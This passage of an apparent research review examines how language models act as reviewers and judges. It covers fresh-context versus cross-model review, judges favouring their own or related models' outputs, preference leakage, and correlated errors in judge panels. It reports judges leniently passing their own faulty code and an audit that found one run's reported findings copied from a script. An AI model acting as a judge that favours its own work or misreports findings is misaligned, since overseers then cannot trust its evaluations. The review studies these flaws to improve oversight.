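Without the request, F1 was 4.8 points higher for Claude in a fresh session, 3.0 higher for Gemini Flash, 2.2 higher for Gemini Pro and 0.2 lower for GPT-5.4. Song hypothesizes that a reviewer without the request can't tick off its requirements and has to examine the work itself. But the difference for Claude was not significant, Song did not test the other differences for significance, and the gain for Flash falls to 0.9 points if failed sessions count as zero.

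Other evidence shows that withholding context can help or harm. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, had Gemini 2.5 Flash judge short factual answers without access to the source material. It flagged 54% of the correct answers as wrong when it saw the question, and 20% when it saw only the answer. They suggest that the question led the judge to think of its own answer and reject anything different, although the wording of the prompt also changed.

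In another test, the judge saw a user's request but not its constraints, such as length, format and keywords. The share of constraints met fell by 8.0 points when the original models revised their work using the judge's reports, but rose by 5.9 points when they were simply told to revise.

The task description can also affect how strict a reviewer is. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, Dong (2026) had a model review single steps of scientific programs. When the prompt presented the whole problem as the task, eight readings flagged 87.7% of the defective steps and 68.7% of the correct ones, sometimes because one step did not solve the entire problem. Focusing the prompt on the step lowered these figures to 72.8% and 36.0%.

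Song's experiment can't fully measure how much hiding the request weakens a review, because the planted errors were changes to finished work, not failures to follow instructions. Suppose a user asks for a program that lists the newest files first, and the model writes one that correctly lists the oldest first. A reviewer that sees only the program can't tell that the order is wrong.

### The audit and the limits of the design

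Before the final analysis, Song audited all 900 records. No raw output survives for the 360 Claude sessions, because the session that launched the reviews copied their findings into files. In one run of same-session review, 92% of the descriptions appeared word for word in the script that had created the files. Song could not confirm that the descriptions were genuine model output and excluded all 30 sessions in that run. The other Claude records remain unverified.

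Song also excluded 14 outside reviews that had crashed, timed out or returned unreadable output, leaving 856 sessions. The exclusions matter because the differences are small. Removing the suspect run raised the F1 of same-session review from 24.5% to 27.1% and cut fresh-context review's lead from 4.1 points to 1.5.

Claude wrote every artifact, so the study can't show whether GPT-5.4 would also outscore Claude when reviewing GPT-5.4's own work. Each tier of outside reviewer had only one model, so Song can't separate a reviewer's strength from its identity. No outside model reviewed the artifact inside the original conversation, so Song also can't tell whether a new session matters more or less when the model changes too. A factorial design would test this.

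Claude inserted the errors on instruction, so they may differ from the mistakes it makes by accident. The experiment therefore doesn't directly test the usual argument for cross-evaluation, which is that a model overlooks its own natural errors. Nobody independently checked the list of errors. GPT-5.4 ran in a coding tool that could read files in its working directory, and Song has no record of which directory that was. GPT-5.4 may have had access to the answer files, although none of its findings mentioned them.

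The automatic matcher adds further uncertainty. It could credit a finding that pointed to the right line but described a different problem. Fresh-context review scored 28.6% in this study and 37.6% in *More Rounds, More Noise*, on the same artifacts and with the same model. Song attributes the increase to the improved matcher, but the later reviews also listed more findings per artifact (9.3 instead of 4.5), which a matcher can't change. The 9-point increase is much larger than GPT-5.4's lead over fresh-context Claude.

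### Which conclusions survive

Adding a GPT-5.4 review to a Claude review found more of these planted errors than adding another Claude review, which is the best-supported result. The overlap figures suggest that the two models catch partly different errors. The data do not show that the difference between the models caused the gain, that fresh-context review beats a single same-session review, or that cross-evaluation is generally better than self-assessment.

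Song checked an older dataset of natural errors and found no comparable gain. A mixed pair of reviewers caught 0.5 points more than two reviews by the model that produced the responses (interval −1.2 to 2.2). But the models and the type of task were different, so this doesn't refute the main result.

*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 as both writer and reviewer on 116 programming problems, with the reviewer writing the final program. GPT-5.5 alone solved 71.6%. Reviewing its own drafts raised this to 84.5%, and having Claude review them instead raised it to 89.7%. Claude alone solved 91.4%. Its own reviews left this unchanged, while GPT-5.5's reviews fixed 3 programs but broke 13, lowering the score to 82.8%. Cross-evaluation therefore helped only when the better programmer was the reviewer. Part of the gain from Claude's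 reviews may have come from Claude solving the problems itself, since the reviewer could rewrite the whole program.

A second model can also help by rejecting fewer correct solutions. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (Tanveer, 2026), Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite solved 100 olympiad maths problems and revised any solution that a reviewer rejected. When it reviewed its own solutions, it rejected 85% of the wrong ones but also 35% of the correct ones. An outside model, gpt-oss-20b, rejected 56% of the wrong ones and 2% of the correct ones. Final accuracy rose from 52% to 58% with self-review and to 64% with the outside reviewer, though the difference between the two reviewers was not significant. Review by a much weaker outside model, Llama-3.1-8B, changed none of the answers.

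Which of two reviewers catches more errors can depend on how strictly each one judges. Dong compared GPT-5.6 Terra with a Claude model as reviewers of code by Claude Haiku 4.5, pooling eight readings by each. When only findings serious enough to block the code counted, GPT-5.6 Terra caught 30.0% of the defective programs and wrongly flagged 16.0% of the correct ones, compared with 3.6% and 3.3% for Claude. When every finding counted, Claude caught 59.1% and wrongly flagged 34.0%, compared with 34.5% and 19.3% for GPT-5.6 Terra. The two models ran with different sampling settings, so the differences may not come from the models alone. But the results show that a reviewer can appear to miss errors that it reported and judged too minor to block the code.

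## Measuring whether judges favour their own outputs

A judge may have to score or rank its own outputs among others. Studies since Zheng and colleagues' have had enough data to test whether judges favour their own answers, but their results range from no self-preference to a judge that was 20 times as likely to pass its own faulty code as other developers' faulty code. Much of the disagreement arises because the studies separate bias from quality in different ways.

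### Why a win rate can't settle the question

Suppose two judges, S and W, each compare 100 of their own answers with a rival's. S's answer is better in 70 of its comparisons, and W's is better in 30 of its own. S picks the worse answer 20% of the time, whoever wrote it, so it makes mistakes but doesn't favour itself. W picks its own answer 90% of the time when that answer is better and 40% of the time when it is worse.

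| | Judge S (unbiased) | Judge W (biased) |
|---|---|---|
| Picks its own answer when it is better | 56 of 70 | 27 of 30 |
| Picks its own answer when it is worse | 6 of 30 | 28 of 70 |
| Own-answer win rate | 62% | 55% |
| Win rate minus share of better answers | −8 points | +25 points |

The unbiased judge has the higher win rate. Subtracting the share of each judge's answers that really were better ranks the two judges correctly, but S still doesn't score zero. Random mistakes pull any win rate towards 50%, so after the subtraction an unbiased judge with good answers looks biased against them, and one with poor answers looks biased in their favour. A judge that chose at random, and whose answers were better only 10% of the time, would score +40.

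### Tasks with checkable answers

*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used maths, general-knowledge and programming problems whose answers a program can check. Eleven open models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, judged their own answers against those of the same seven comparison models. They saw each pair in both orders, without being told which model had written which answer.

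Models that were better at solving the problems preferred their own answers more often, and this preference was mostly justified. When exactly one answer was right and the largest Qwen or Llama judge chose its own, that choice was correct about 95% of the time in maths and 81–89% of the time on the other two tests. But when the judge's own answer was wrong and the rival's was right, stronger models tended to choose their own answer more often. Qwen2.5-72B did so in 86% of such cases in maths and 73% in general knowledge.

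A separate team, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), seems to have found the opposite in *Beyond the Surface*, with larger models less biased than small ones. They used open-ended requests and judged quality by the combined verdict of three other models, which matched human annotators on 74% of 100 test pairs. Their bias score is the win rate a judge gives its own answers minus the win rate those answers get from the combined verdict. In comparisons against Llama-3.1-70B, the score was 41.7 points for Qwen2.5-0.5B and 2.1 for Qwen2.5-14B.

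The teams' different metrics can explain much of this conflict. The second team's score pools all questions, as in the last row of the table above, so a tiny model that judges almost at random will get a high score if its answers are poor. The first team looked only at cases where the judge was wrong. Strong models have few such cases, so even if they often choose badly in them, the pooled score barely changes.

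### Comparing with other models' wrong answers

Even the 86% figure doesn't prove favouritism. A judge that made a mistake while solving a problem may make it again while judging, and then prefer any answer that contains it. In the coat example, a model that thinks the two price changes cancel out might choose $80 over $75 no matter who wrote the $80 answer.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judge's failed answer with another model's failed answer to the same question. Suppose the judge gives its own $80 answer a 70% chance of beating the correct one, and gives another model's wrong answer a 60% chance. Only the difference of 10 points counts as self-preference:

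excess = P(judge picks its own worse answer) − P(judge picks another model's worse answer)

They applied this to four earlier experimental designs, with 37,448 evaluation pairs. On average, about 90% of the measured self-preference disappeared, and about half of the results lost statistical significance. The average covers very different cases:

| Judge and task | Probability of picking its own worse answer | Excess over other models' worse answers |
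|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, open-ended requests | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| Qwen2.5-32B, open-ended requests | 22.3% | +11.9 points |
| Llama-3.1-70B, maths | 28.3% | −2.1 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B, maths | 54.1% | +20.0 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B, general knowledge | 65.4% | +23.3 points |
| GPT-4, news summaries | 49.2% | −17.8 points |

The first two rows help reconcile the two Chen teams' findings. Qwen2.5-0.5B chose at close to chance whether or not the worse answer was its own, so its large score in *Beyond the Surface* probably reflects poor judging. The 32-billion-parameter model made far fewer bad choices, but those it made tended to favour its own answers. The result for Qwen2.5-72B in maths is based on only 20 wrong answers.

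The baseline may also remove too much. The control answers could come from any other model that had failed the question, apparently including models from the judge's own family. If judges favour those models too, part of that bias ends up in the baseline. The matching ensures only that both answers lost to the same reference, so one could still be much worse than the other. However, Roytburg and colleagues got similar but less precise results when they used only control answers with the same mistake, or only models of similar ability.

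### Yes-or-no checks with objective answers

A judge can also check one output against a list of requirements, such as "contains no commas". *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested whether checking such narrow requirements prevents self-preference. Twelve models judged one another's responses to 541 writing prompts whose requirements a program can check. They also predicted whether solutions to 177 programming problems would pass each of 5,685 tests.

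The self-preference ratio is a judge's false acceptance rate on its own outputs divided by its average rate on outputs from other families, so 1 means no self-preference. On the writing prompts, most ratios were between 1 and 1.5, and few differed significantly from 1. On the code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a ratio of 1.78, gpt-oss-120B 5.97 and GPT-5 20.15 (95% confidence interval 16.57 to 24.58). Qwen3-235B had a ratio of 0.83, so it was no more lenient with its own code than with code from other families.

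A ratio of 20 can look more alarming than it is. GPT-5's verdicts on the code were 97% accurate, so it rarely passed other models' failures, and dividing by such a small rate produces a large ratio. If a judge passed 20% of its own failures and 1% of other models', the ratio would be 20 and the difference 19 percentage points. If it passed 60% and 50%, the ratio would be only 1.2, but the difference would still be 10 points. The ratio also excludes related models from the comparison group, while the "narcissists" baseline apparently includes them. Using a ratio and excluding related models explain part of the gap between the studies' headline results.

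The errors made by models that code well could be harder to spot. Pombal and colleagues grouped the solutions by how accurately all twelve judges had assessed them. GPT-5's ratio was about 14 in the two hardest groups, 7 in the next and zero in the easiest. For gpt-oss-120B, the ratio dropped to 1.13 in the hardest group. Difficulty therefore explains some of the effect, but not most of GPT-5's. GPT-5 may have misread a problem in the same way when writing the code and when judging it, which would look like favouritism even if it had no preference for its own text.

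The studies also disagree about whether reasoning before the verdict helps. Chen and colleagues found that it substantially reduced how often judges chose their own wrong answers. Roytburg and colleagues found inconsistent effects on the excess, which seemed to rise for Qwen models. On the writing prompts, more reasoning made GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 slightly more accurate but did not lower their self-preference ratios. The baseline could explain the disagreement. If reasoning helps a judge catch everyone's errors, the judge will choose its own wrong answers less often but may still be just as lenient towards itself relative to others.

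### Open-ended work

Most work that people give to judges has no answer key. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, used human scores instead. Nine models answered 596 prompts and judged all the answers on qualities such as helpfulness and completeness, and three trained people rated each answer. The researchers then fitted a regression, which in simplified form is:

judge's score = judge's leniency + *β* × human score + *γ* (if the answer is its own) + *λ* (if it is a relative's) + error

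The coefficient *β* measures how closely the judge follows the human scores, and *γ* measures its self-preference. In one simulated example, *β* is 0.8 and *γ* is 0.25. If people give two answers 0.5 each, the judge gives 0.65 to its own and 0.40 to the other.

GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own outputs, two older Claude models showed almost no bias, and Llama 3 8B scored its own outputs too low. The biases were small, but so were the differences between models, most of which averaged between 0.90 and 1.0. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet differed by about 0.02, which is similar to the size of the bias. The adjustment for answer quality depends on how good the human scores are. If people miss real differences that the judge detects, a model with better answers will appear to favour itself.

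In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight recent models answered 620 questions from practising doctors, and each model then ranked all eight anonymous answers to each question. The researchers compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave that same answer, which controls for the answer's quality. On average, models ranked their own answers 1.22 places higher than the other models did (interval 1.18 to 1.26).

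The table adds average ranks calculated from the published win rates and differences.

| Judge | Own-answer win rate | Own answer's rank from other judges | Rank from its author | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.5% | 4.7 | 1.7 | +2.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 93.7% | 3.7 | 1.4 | +2.22 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.4% | 2.0 | 1.0 | +0.97 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 30.2% | 6.6 | 5.9 | +0.73 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 18.8% | 7.0 | 6.7 | +0.32 |

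Opus has the highest win rate and Sol the largest difference, but the differences don't reliably rank the judges by bias either. The other judges already placed Opus second on average, so its difference could hardly exceed 1. The two Qwen models' answers ranked near the bottom, so random errors alone would tend to move them up.

Scores and ranks can disagree, as they did for Terra. It scored its own answers 0.75 points lower, on a five-point scale, than other judges scored them, but ranked them 2.22 places higher. This can happen when a judge is strict with all answers but less strict with its own.

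Physicians had not finished reviewing the answers, so some judges may have been right to disagree with the others. But the judges can't all have ranked their own answers correctly, because those ranks average about 3.4 and the ranks in any list of eight must average 4.5. Judges also favoured their own answers in simulated consultations with patients, by between 0.53 and 0.62 places.

Researchers can also test whether a judge prefers its own outputs to human work. Ansari and colleagues cite an earlier study in which judges favoured AI answers to clinical questions over human ones, largely because of their length and wording. Such a result doesn't separate self-preference from a general preference for AI-written text. Having the same judges compare the human work with another model's output would help separate them.

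### Familiar text, length and recognition

Part of the remaining preference may come from familiarity. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text, and it is usually low for the model's own text. If judges favour text because it is predictable, they should favour equally predictable text from any source. Pombal and colleagues therefore compared outputs with similar perplexity. In the quarter of outputs with the lowest perplexity for each judge, the self-preference ratio was still 1.48 for code, but only 1.03 for medical conversations. The higher-perplexity quarters contained too few of the judges' own outputs for a reliable comparison. The test covered only the nine models with open weights, so it can't explain GPT-5's ratio of 20.

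In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) found a larger role for familiarity when judges assessed text from models in their own family. The judges assigned tokens in this text about twice the probability they assigned to tokens in other models' text. Adjusting for this difference reduced the same-family coefficient by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116, which was still significant. The two results are compatible, since both leave some preference unexplained. They also concern different tasks and relationships, so the 61% doesn't apply to self-preference in general. The adjustment doesn't prove that familiarity causes the preference, because predictable text may also reflect reasoning or standards similar to the judge's.

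*Beyond the Surface* tested the effect of style by having DeepSeek-V3 rewrite two models' answers in the same style. The self-preference score fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points for Llama-3.1-8B and from 3.3 to 1.4 for Llama-3.1-70B. The rewriting preserved most of the content, but it may have narrowed the gap in quality between the answers, which would lower this score even for a judge that chose at random.

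Length affects scores in general, but it doesn't consistently explain self-preference. Most judges give longer answers better marks, whether or not they wrote them, and in the medical study doubling an answer's length went with a gain of 1.31 places. Judges' extra favour for their own work was smaller for unusually long answers to the doctors' questions, but larger for unusually long consultations. In *Play Favorites*, controlling for length left the self-preference estimates virtually unchanged once the regression included human scores. Pombal and colleagues, however, found higher ratios for longer outputs, perhaps because errors in long outputs are harder to find.

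A judge might also recognise its own work. Pombal and colleagues asked judges whether they had written each output, then grouped the judges' own outputs by their answers. For code, the self-preference ratio was 1.88 when the judge said it had written the output and 0.72 when it said it hadn't. This is consistent with recognition making judges more lenient, but judges may instead be more likely to claim work that looks correct to them.

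### What happens when the judge sees a label

In the medical study, showing judges the name of the model behind each answer slightly weakened their preference for their own answers. On 200 questions, the average difference fell from 1.24 places to 1.15. If the preference came from judges recognising their own answers, showing the names should have strengthened it. Hiding names is a poor safeguard in that setting, because the preference is present without them.

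Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, found that labels could strongly bias judges. To leave no writing style to recognise, they had ten models each make 30 selections of 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200. The models' selections differed enough that a simple classifier could identify which model had made one 50.7% of the time, against 10% by chance.

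Without labels, seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores. Much of the difference reflected the quality of the selections. Kimi K2.6, for example, gave its own selections 1.09 points more on a seven-point scale, but nearly every other judge also rated them highly. After adjustments for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, an average self-preference of 0.18 points remained. This disappeared when the researchers dropped two judges that gave almost everything the same few scores. There was also no significant average effect in a statistical model that kept all ten judges but let the effect vary between them. The judges differed considerably, and some may have favoured their own selections while others marked theirs down.

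The researchers then told judges that a selection was either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model", sometimes falsely. The same selection scored 0.43 points higher when labelled as the judge's own, while its true author made almost no difference. Compared with their scores for unlabelled selections, six judges gave higher scores under the "own" label and lower scores under the "another model" label. Claude Opus 4.7 only raised scores under the "own" label, and GPT-5.5 only lowered them under the "another model" label. In a follow-up with research proposals, the "own" label raised overall scores by about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale but lowered feasibility scores.

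Several differences in design could explain why labels mattered here and not in the medical study. The medical judges saw model names, and a model may not know which name is its own, whereas the label "your own selection" is unambiguous. The medical labels were also always true, so they may have added little to a preference already produced by the text. Finally, the medical judges ranked eight full answers side by side, while the story judges scored one bare list at a time and had less other information to judge by. Labelling another model's medical answer "your own answer" would show which of these differences matters.

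In the story task, models did not favour their own outputs when these were unlabelled, so a model's taste in story elements was not enough to produce self-preference. This also suggests that much of the self-preference in other studies comes from something in written answers, such as style or reasoning.

Authorship labels can confound any comparison of self-assessment with cross-evaluation. If one prompt introduces a draft as the judge's own work and another introduces it as a different model's, the scores could differ even if the same model did both evaluations. Researchers can avoid this by leaving authorship out of both prompts or using the same label in each. The draft must also appear at the same point in both conversations, since its position can affect whether a model notices an error.

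### Preference for relatives

Replacing a judge with another model from the same developer may not remove the bias. In *Play Favorites*, GPT and Claude judges favoured other models from their own developer, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. On the programming tests, GPT-5 was 11.91 times as likely to pass a faulty solution from a related model as one from an unrelated model. For gpt-oss-120B, the ratio was 8.95 for solutions from related models and 5.97 for its own.

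The medical study also suggests that judges favour answers from their own model family. Judges ranked their family's two answers 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did. Ansari and colleagues caution that this average includes rankings by the model that wrote each answer. However, the two published averages together imply that the other model in the family ranked the answer about 1.2 places higher than unrelated judges did, nearly as much as the 1.4 for the model that wrote it. If only the model that wrote the answer had favoured it, the family average would have been about 0.6.

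Answer quality can also distort measurements of a judge's preference for its own family. Awuni and colleagues had judges from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi families compare answers from all four, but no model judged its own answers. The winner of each comparison got one point, or each answer got half a point if the judge called a tie or changed its choice when the order changed. A natural measure of bias is the average score a judge gave other models in its own family minus the average it gave models from other families. The results correlated almost perfectly with the quality of each family's answers (*r* = 0.95), with Qwen appearing strongly biased and Yi appearing neutral.

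The corrected measure fixes the answers and changes the judge:

| | Qwen answers | Yi answers |
|---|---|---|
| Support from the same-family judge | 0.620 | 0.497 |
| Average support that judge gave other families | 0.460 | 0.501 |
| Average support from the other three judges | 0.544 | 0.421 |
| Difference with the judge fixed | +0.160 | −0.004 |
| Difference with the answers fixed | +0.076 | +0.076 |

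Qwen's judge seemed more biased than it was because all the judges rated Qwen's answers highly. Yi's judge was equally biased, but this was hidden because all the judges rated Yi's answers poorly. The averages from the grid of solvers and verifiers had a similar weakness, because they also compared different solvers under the same verifier. After the correction, judges from all four families favoured answers from related models, by an average of 6.7 percentage points (interval 5.3 to 8.4). A smaller set of comparisons also had human verdicts, and using these as a measure of quality did not reduce the effect.

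The judges were older open models, and they chose a different winner in 55.4% of cases when the order of the answers changed. Splitting the points in those cases cancels any preference for one position but also hides any family preference, so the true effect may be larger.

### Preference leakage

A judge may even favour a model from another developer if that model learned from the judge's outputs. Suppose a company trains its assistant on answers written by GPT-5, then uses GPT-5 to compare the assistant with a competitor's. Although the assistant has different weights, it may have picked up GPT-5's style, reasoning habits and mistakes. Researchers call this problem preference leakage. *Preference Leakage* (Li and colleagues, 2025), cited by Pombal and colleagues, found that judges can favour models trained on data the judges had generated.

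A related experiment in *Beyond the Surface* trained two different kinds of model on the same data. Self-preference fell in both, probably because their answers became more alike and each judge had fewer distinctive features of its own to favour. This would not make either judge neutral towards a third model with different training, since both might now favour the same style.

Leakage makes it harder to choose a neutral judge, since developers often train on other models' outputs without fully disclosing their data. Researchers could test for leakage directly by training two copies of one model on answers from two different judges, then having both judges compare the copies' answers. If each judge favoured the copy trained on its own answers, the training data would be the most likely cause, because the copies would otherwise be identical.

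## Panels of judges and the errors they share

A common remedy for a judge that favours its own answers, or those of related models, is a panel of models from several developers, so that no single judge's bias decides the result. Verga and colleagues found less of this bias in their panel than in one large judge. But a vote can cancel only the errors that judges don't share, and they share so many that a panel is often less accurate than its best member.

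### Nine judges, about two independent votes

Kohli tested nine judges from seven model families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 1,000 items from each of three datasets. On MNLI and SNLI, the judges decided whether one sentence implied a second, contradicted it, or did neither. On AlphaNLI, they picked the more plausible of two explanations. Each item came with labels from 100 people, and Kohli treated the most common label as correct. On a fourth test, RewardBench, the judges picked the better of two responses.

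| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean error correlation | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| Effective number of judges | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 | 1.99 |
| Majority vote of the panel | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
| Simulated vote of independent judges | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |

On MNLI, the panel beat the best judge by two items in 1,000. On the other tests, the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 points. For six of the nine judges, Kohli found that leaving out that one judge improved the panel's MNLI vote. Dropping Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose errors closely matched those of Claude and GPT-4o, added 1.3 points.

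Choosing judges from different developers did little to reduce shared errors. On MNLI, errors correlated at about 0.44 for two judges from the same developer and 0.39 for two from different developers. The three most correlated pairs all combined judges from different developers, with Claude and Gemini the highest at 0.60. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the mean correlation to 0.46 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%.

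Other ways of counting the votes made little difference. Weighting each judge by its accuracy gave 72.2% on MNLI. The Dawid–Skene method, which estimates each judge's error rates from the pattern of agreement alone, gave 70.7%.

### What the 22-point shortfall means

The last row of the table comes from a simulation. Kohli measured how often each judge gave each label when a particular label was correct, separately for items with low, medium and high human disagreement. The simulation used those rates to draw nine independent votes for each item and took the majority, repeating this 10,000 times. The simulated judges made the same kinds of mistakes as the real ones, and equally often, but the mistakes no longer clustered on the same items. Their majority vote was right 94% of the time on MNLI, 22 points more than the real panel's, and Kohli attributes the gap to correlated errors.

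The simulation measures difficulty only by human disagreement. An item can be easy for people but mislead every model, and the simulation treats the judges' errors on such an item as independent. The 22 points therefore include any difficulty that models share and people don't. This shared difficulty does lower the panel's accuracy, but the simulation doesn't show that any panel of existing models could reach 94%.

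Nine is also too high a benchmark for the effective number of votes. Kohli simulated ten people by drawing ten labels for each item according to how often the 100 people had chosen each one. These votes had only the item in common, yet on MNLI they carried the information of only 5.8 independent votes, because some items divide people more than others. By the Kish formula, nine such people would be equivalent to about 5.5 independent votes. The judges' 2.18 is well below 5.5, but the gap is smaller than it is with nine.

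Some of the shared errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous items. If 55 people choose one label and 45 choose another, a judge that picks the second is counted as wrong. All nine judges were wrong on 51 MNLI items. Of these, 36 came from the third of items with the most human disagreement, and fewer than half the people had chosen the "correct" label on 22. Ambiguity can't explain all the shared errors, though. On the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the effective number was still only 2.67. It was lowest on RewardBench, where the correct answers don't depend on a vote among annotators.

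*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* accounts for ambiguity by using the spread of human answers as the target. If 60% of people chose one label, 30% another and 10% the third, an ideal panel would split its votes in the same proportions. On the same three language tasks, 32 judges matched the human spread about as well as two to four randomly drawn human labels would. When their answers were scored only as right or wrong, the 32 judges had an effective number of 1.97 to 2.23, no higher than that of Kohli's nine judges.

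### Shared errors across many models

Models outside these panels also share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' multiple-choice answers on two public leaderboards, with 71 models on HELM and 349 on Hugging Face. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on HELM and 42% on Hugging Face. Random choices among the wrong options would have matched 33% and 13% of the time.

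More accurate models shared more errors. In a regression on the HELM data, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average matched about 13.5 points more often than two average models, and having the same developer added only 2.2 points. On the Hugging Face data, the same difference in accuracy added 5 points, a shared developer 6.6, and a shared base architecture 7.6. Models from different developers can also be very similar. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, which have no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the HELM questions that both got wrong.

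Models' wrong answers can easily match more often than random choice would predict, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Mistakes in the answer key would also raise these figures, especially for accurate models. When the key is wrong, every model that gives the right answer is marked as making the same error. Accurate models make fewer real errors, so these false ones make up a larger share of their total.

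Pairwise figures also can't determine how often a whole panel fails. Suppose three judges are each wrong half the time and the errors of any two are uncorrelated. All three could be wrong together on a quarter of the items or on none. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves the general point and measures joint failure. On 330 competition maths problems, 67 models from 21 providers all failed the same 17, or 5.2%. A statistical model fitted to all the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. The excess is uncertain because it rests on so few problems, but no vote among the 67 models' answers could have been more than 94.8% accurate.

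Judges that work in different ways may still make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared three language models with Jev, a classifier that returns only a probability for each permitted verdict. The comparison used Jev's 12 most confident errors from each of seven sets of human-rated work, such as essays and chatbot replies. The language models repeated Jev's wrong verdict 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. Jev's developer hasn't disclosed its training data, so similar data could explain some of the overlap.

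### Choosing a judge in advance

Kohli compares the panel with the best judge, but acknowledges that finding the best judge requires the correct labels. The best judge also changed with the task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 beat the panel by 6.5 points on SNLI, but on MNLI it was right 68.3% of the time, 3.7 points below the panel. The average judge on MNLI was right 67.5% of the time, 4.5 points below the panel.

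Verga and colleagues compared their panel with a single large judge, though Kohli describes the comparison as one with the average judge. A panel can beat both and still lose to its best member, which helps reconcile Kohli's results with the earlier support for panels.

A test of Colombian law had a similar outcome, although its models answered questions rather than judging answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 questions with four options each. The majority vote was right 84.3% of the time, compared with an average of 74.6% for the 15 models. It beat 11 of them, but Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.4, GLM 5.2 and the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro (90.5%), did better. A well-informed user might have preferred any of these four to a vote that also counted Command R, which scored 57.7%.

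When models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but if fifteen models guessed independently at random, at least one would be right on 98.7% of four-option questions. The 98.4% figure is therefore weak evidence that the group "knows" the answers, although Manrique and colleagues conclude that it does and that a vote can't recover them.

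A panel should therefore be compared with the judge that the user would otherwise have chosen. If the user has no labels and the candidate judges seem about equally good, a panel is the safer choice, because it usually beats its average member and avoids the risk of picking a poor one. If one candidate is clearly stronger, adding weak judges is likely to make the verdicts less accurate than its own. A user with labelled items from the task can choose the best judge on half of them and compare it with the panel on the other half. Kohli picked the best judge and scored it on the same items, which slightly inflates its score.

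Labels can also help a user build a better panel. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, replacing at most two judges in panels of the five or seven most accurate raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points. The judges removed were among the six most accurate, and their replacements ranked between 15th and 32nd. The strong judges had been making largely the same errors. Chen likewise found that, at matched quality, a mixed group of models with less correlated errors beat repeated samples from a single model. Both results support using different models, provided they are chosen for their strength and their actual errors.

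### When agreement is still informative

A panel's vote also has a margin, which can indicate how far to trust the result. The table shows how often Kohli's panel was right on MNLI for the most common two-way splits. The last column gives the accuracy expected from independent judges.

| Votes | Items | Panel's accuracy | Independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 to 0 | 319 | 90.9% | 100.0% |
| 8 to 1 | 178 | 78.7% | 99.9% |
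| 7 to 2 | 132 | 62.9% | 99.1% |
| 6 to 3 | 144 | 64.6% | 94.4% |
| 5 to 4 | 116 | 46.6% | 72.1% |

Unanimous verdicts were much more reliable than divided ones, so a user could accept them and send the rest to a person. But about one unanimous verdict in 11 was wrong, far more than would be expected if the judges made errors independently. Even a 7-to-2 majority was right less than two thirds of the time.

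Agreement among repeated answers from one model can be much less informative. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers that 53 members of a university course collected from three GPT-4.1 models. Each model answered each question 50 times, and Ding measured agreement as the share of answers that matched the most common one. The rank correlation between agreement and whether the most common answer was correct ranged from 0.20 to 0.59 across models, prompts and tests.

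The full GPT-4.1 model gave the most consistent answers, but its accuracy rose least when its answers agreed. On graduate-level science questions, at least 80% of its answers matched in 77% of cases. The common answer was right in 52% of those cases, only slightly more than the model's 48% accuracy overall. For the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, prompted to reason step by step, accuracy rose from 58% overall to 72% when agreement was high. Ding's main data include no model trained to reason, so these rates may not apply to current models.

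Agreement was more dependable for deciding how many answers to collect. In a simulation, stopping once the answers reached a consensus used 60% fewer samples with the same error rate. This works even when consensus is a poor sign of accuracy, because further samples would mostly repeat the same answer, right or wrong.

Adding a model from a second developer gave only partial protection against confident errors. In a small follow-up, Ding compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 of the science questions. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both failed 14 of them and chose the same wrong option on 10. Their general preferences for certain options would have produced only about five matches (38%). All four models failed six questions, though Ding cautions that some of the test's answer keys may be faulty or ambiguous.

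### Models that rank one another

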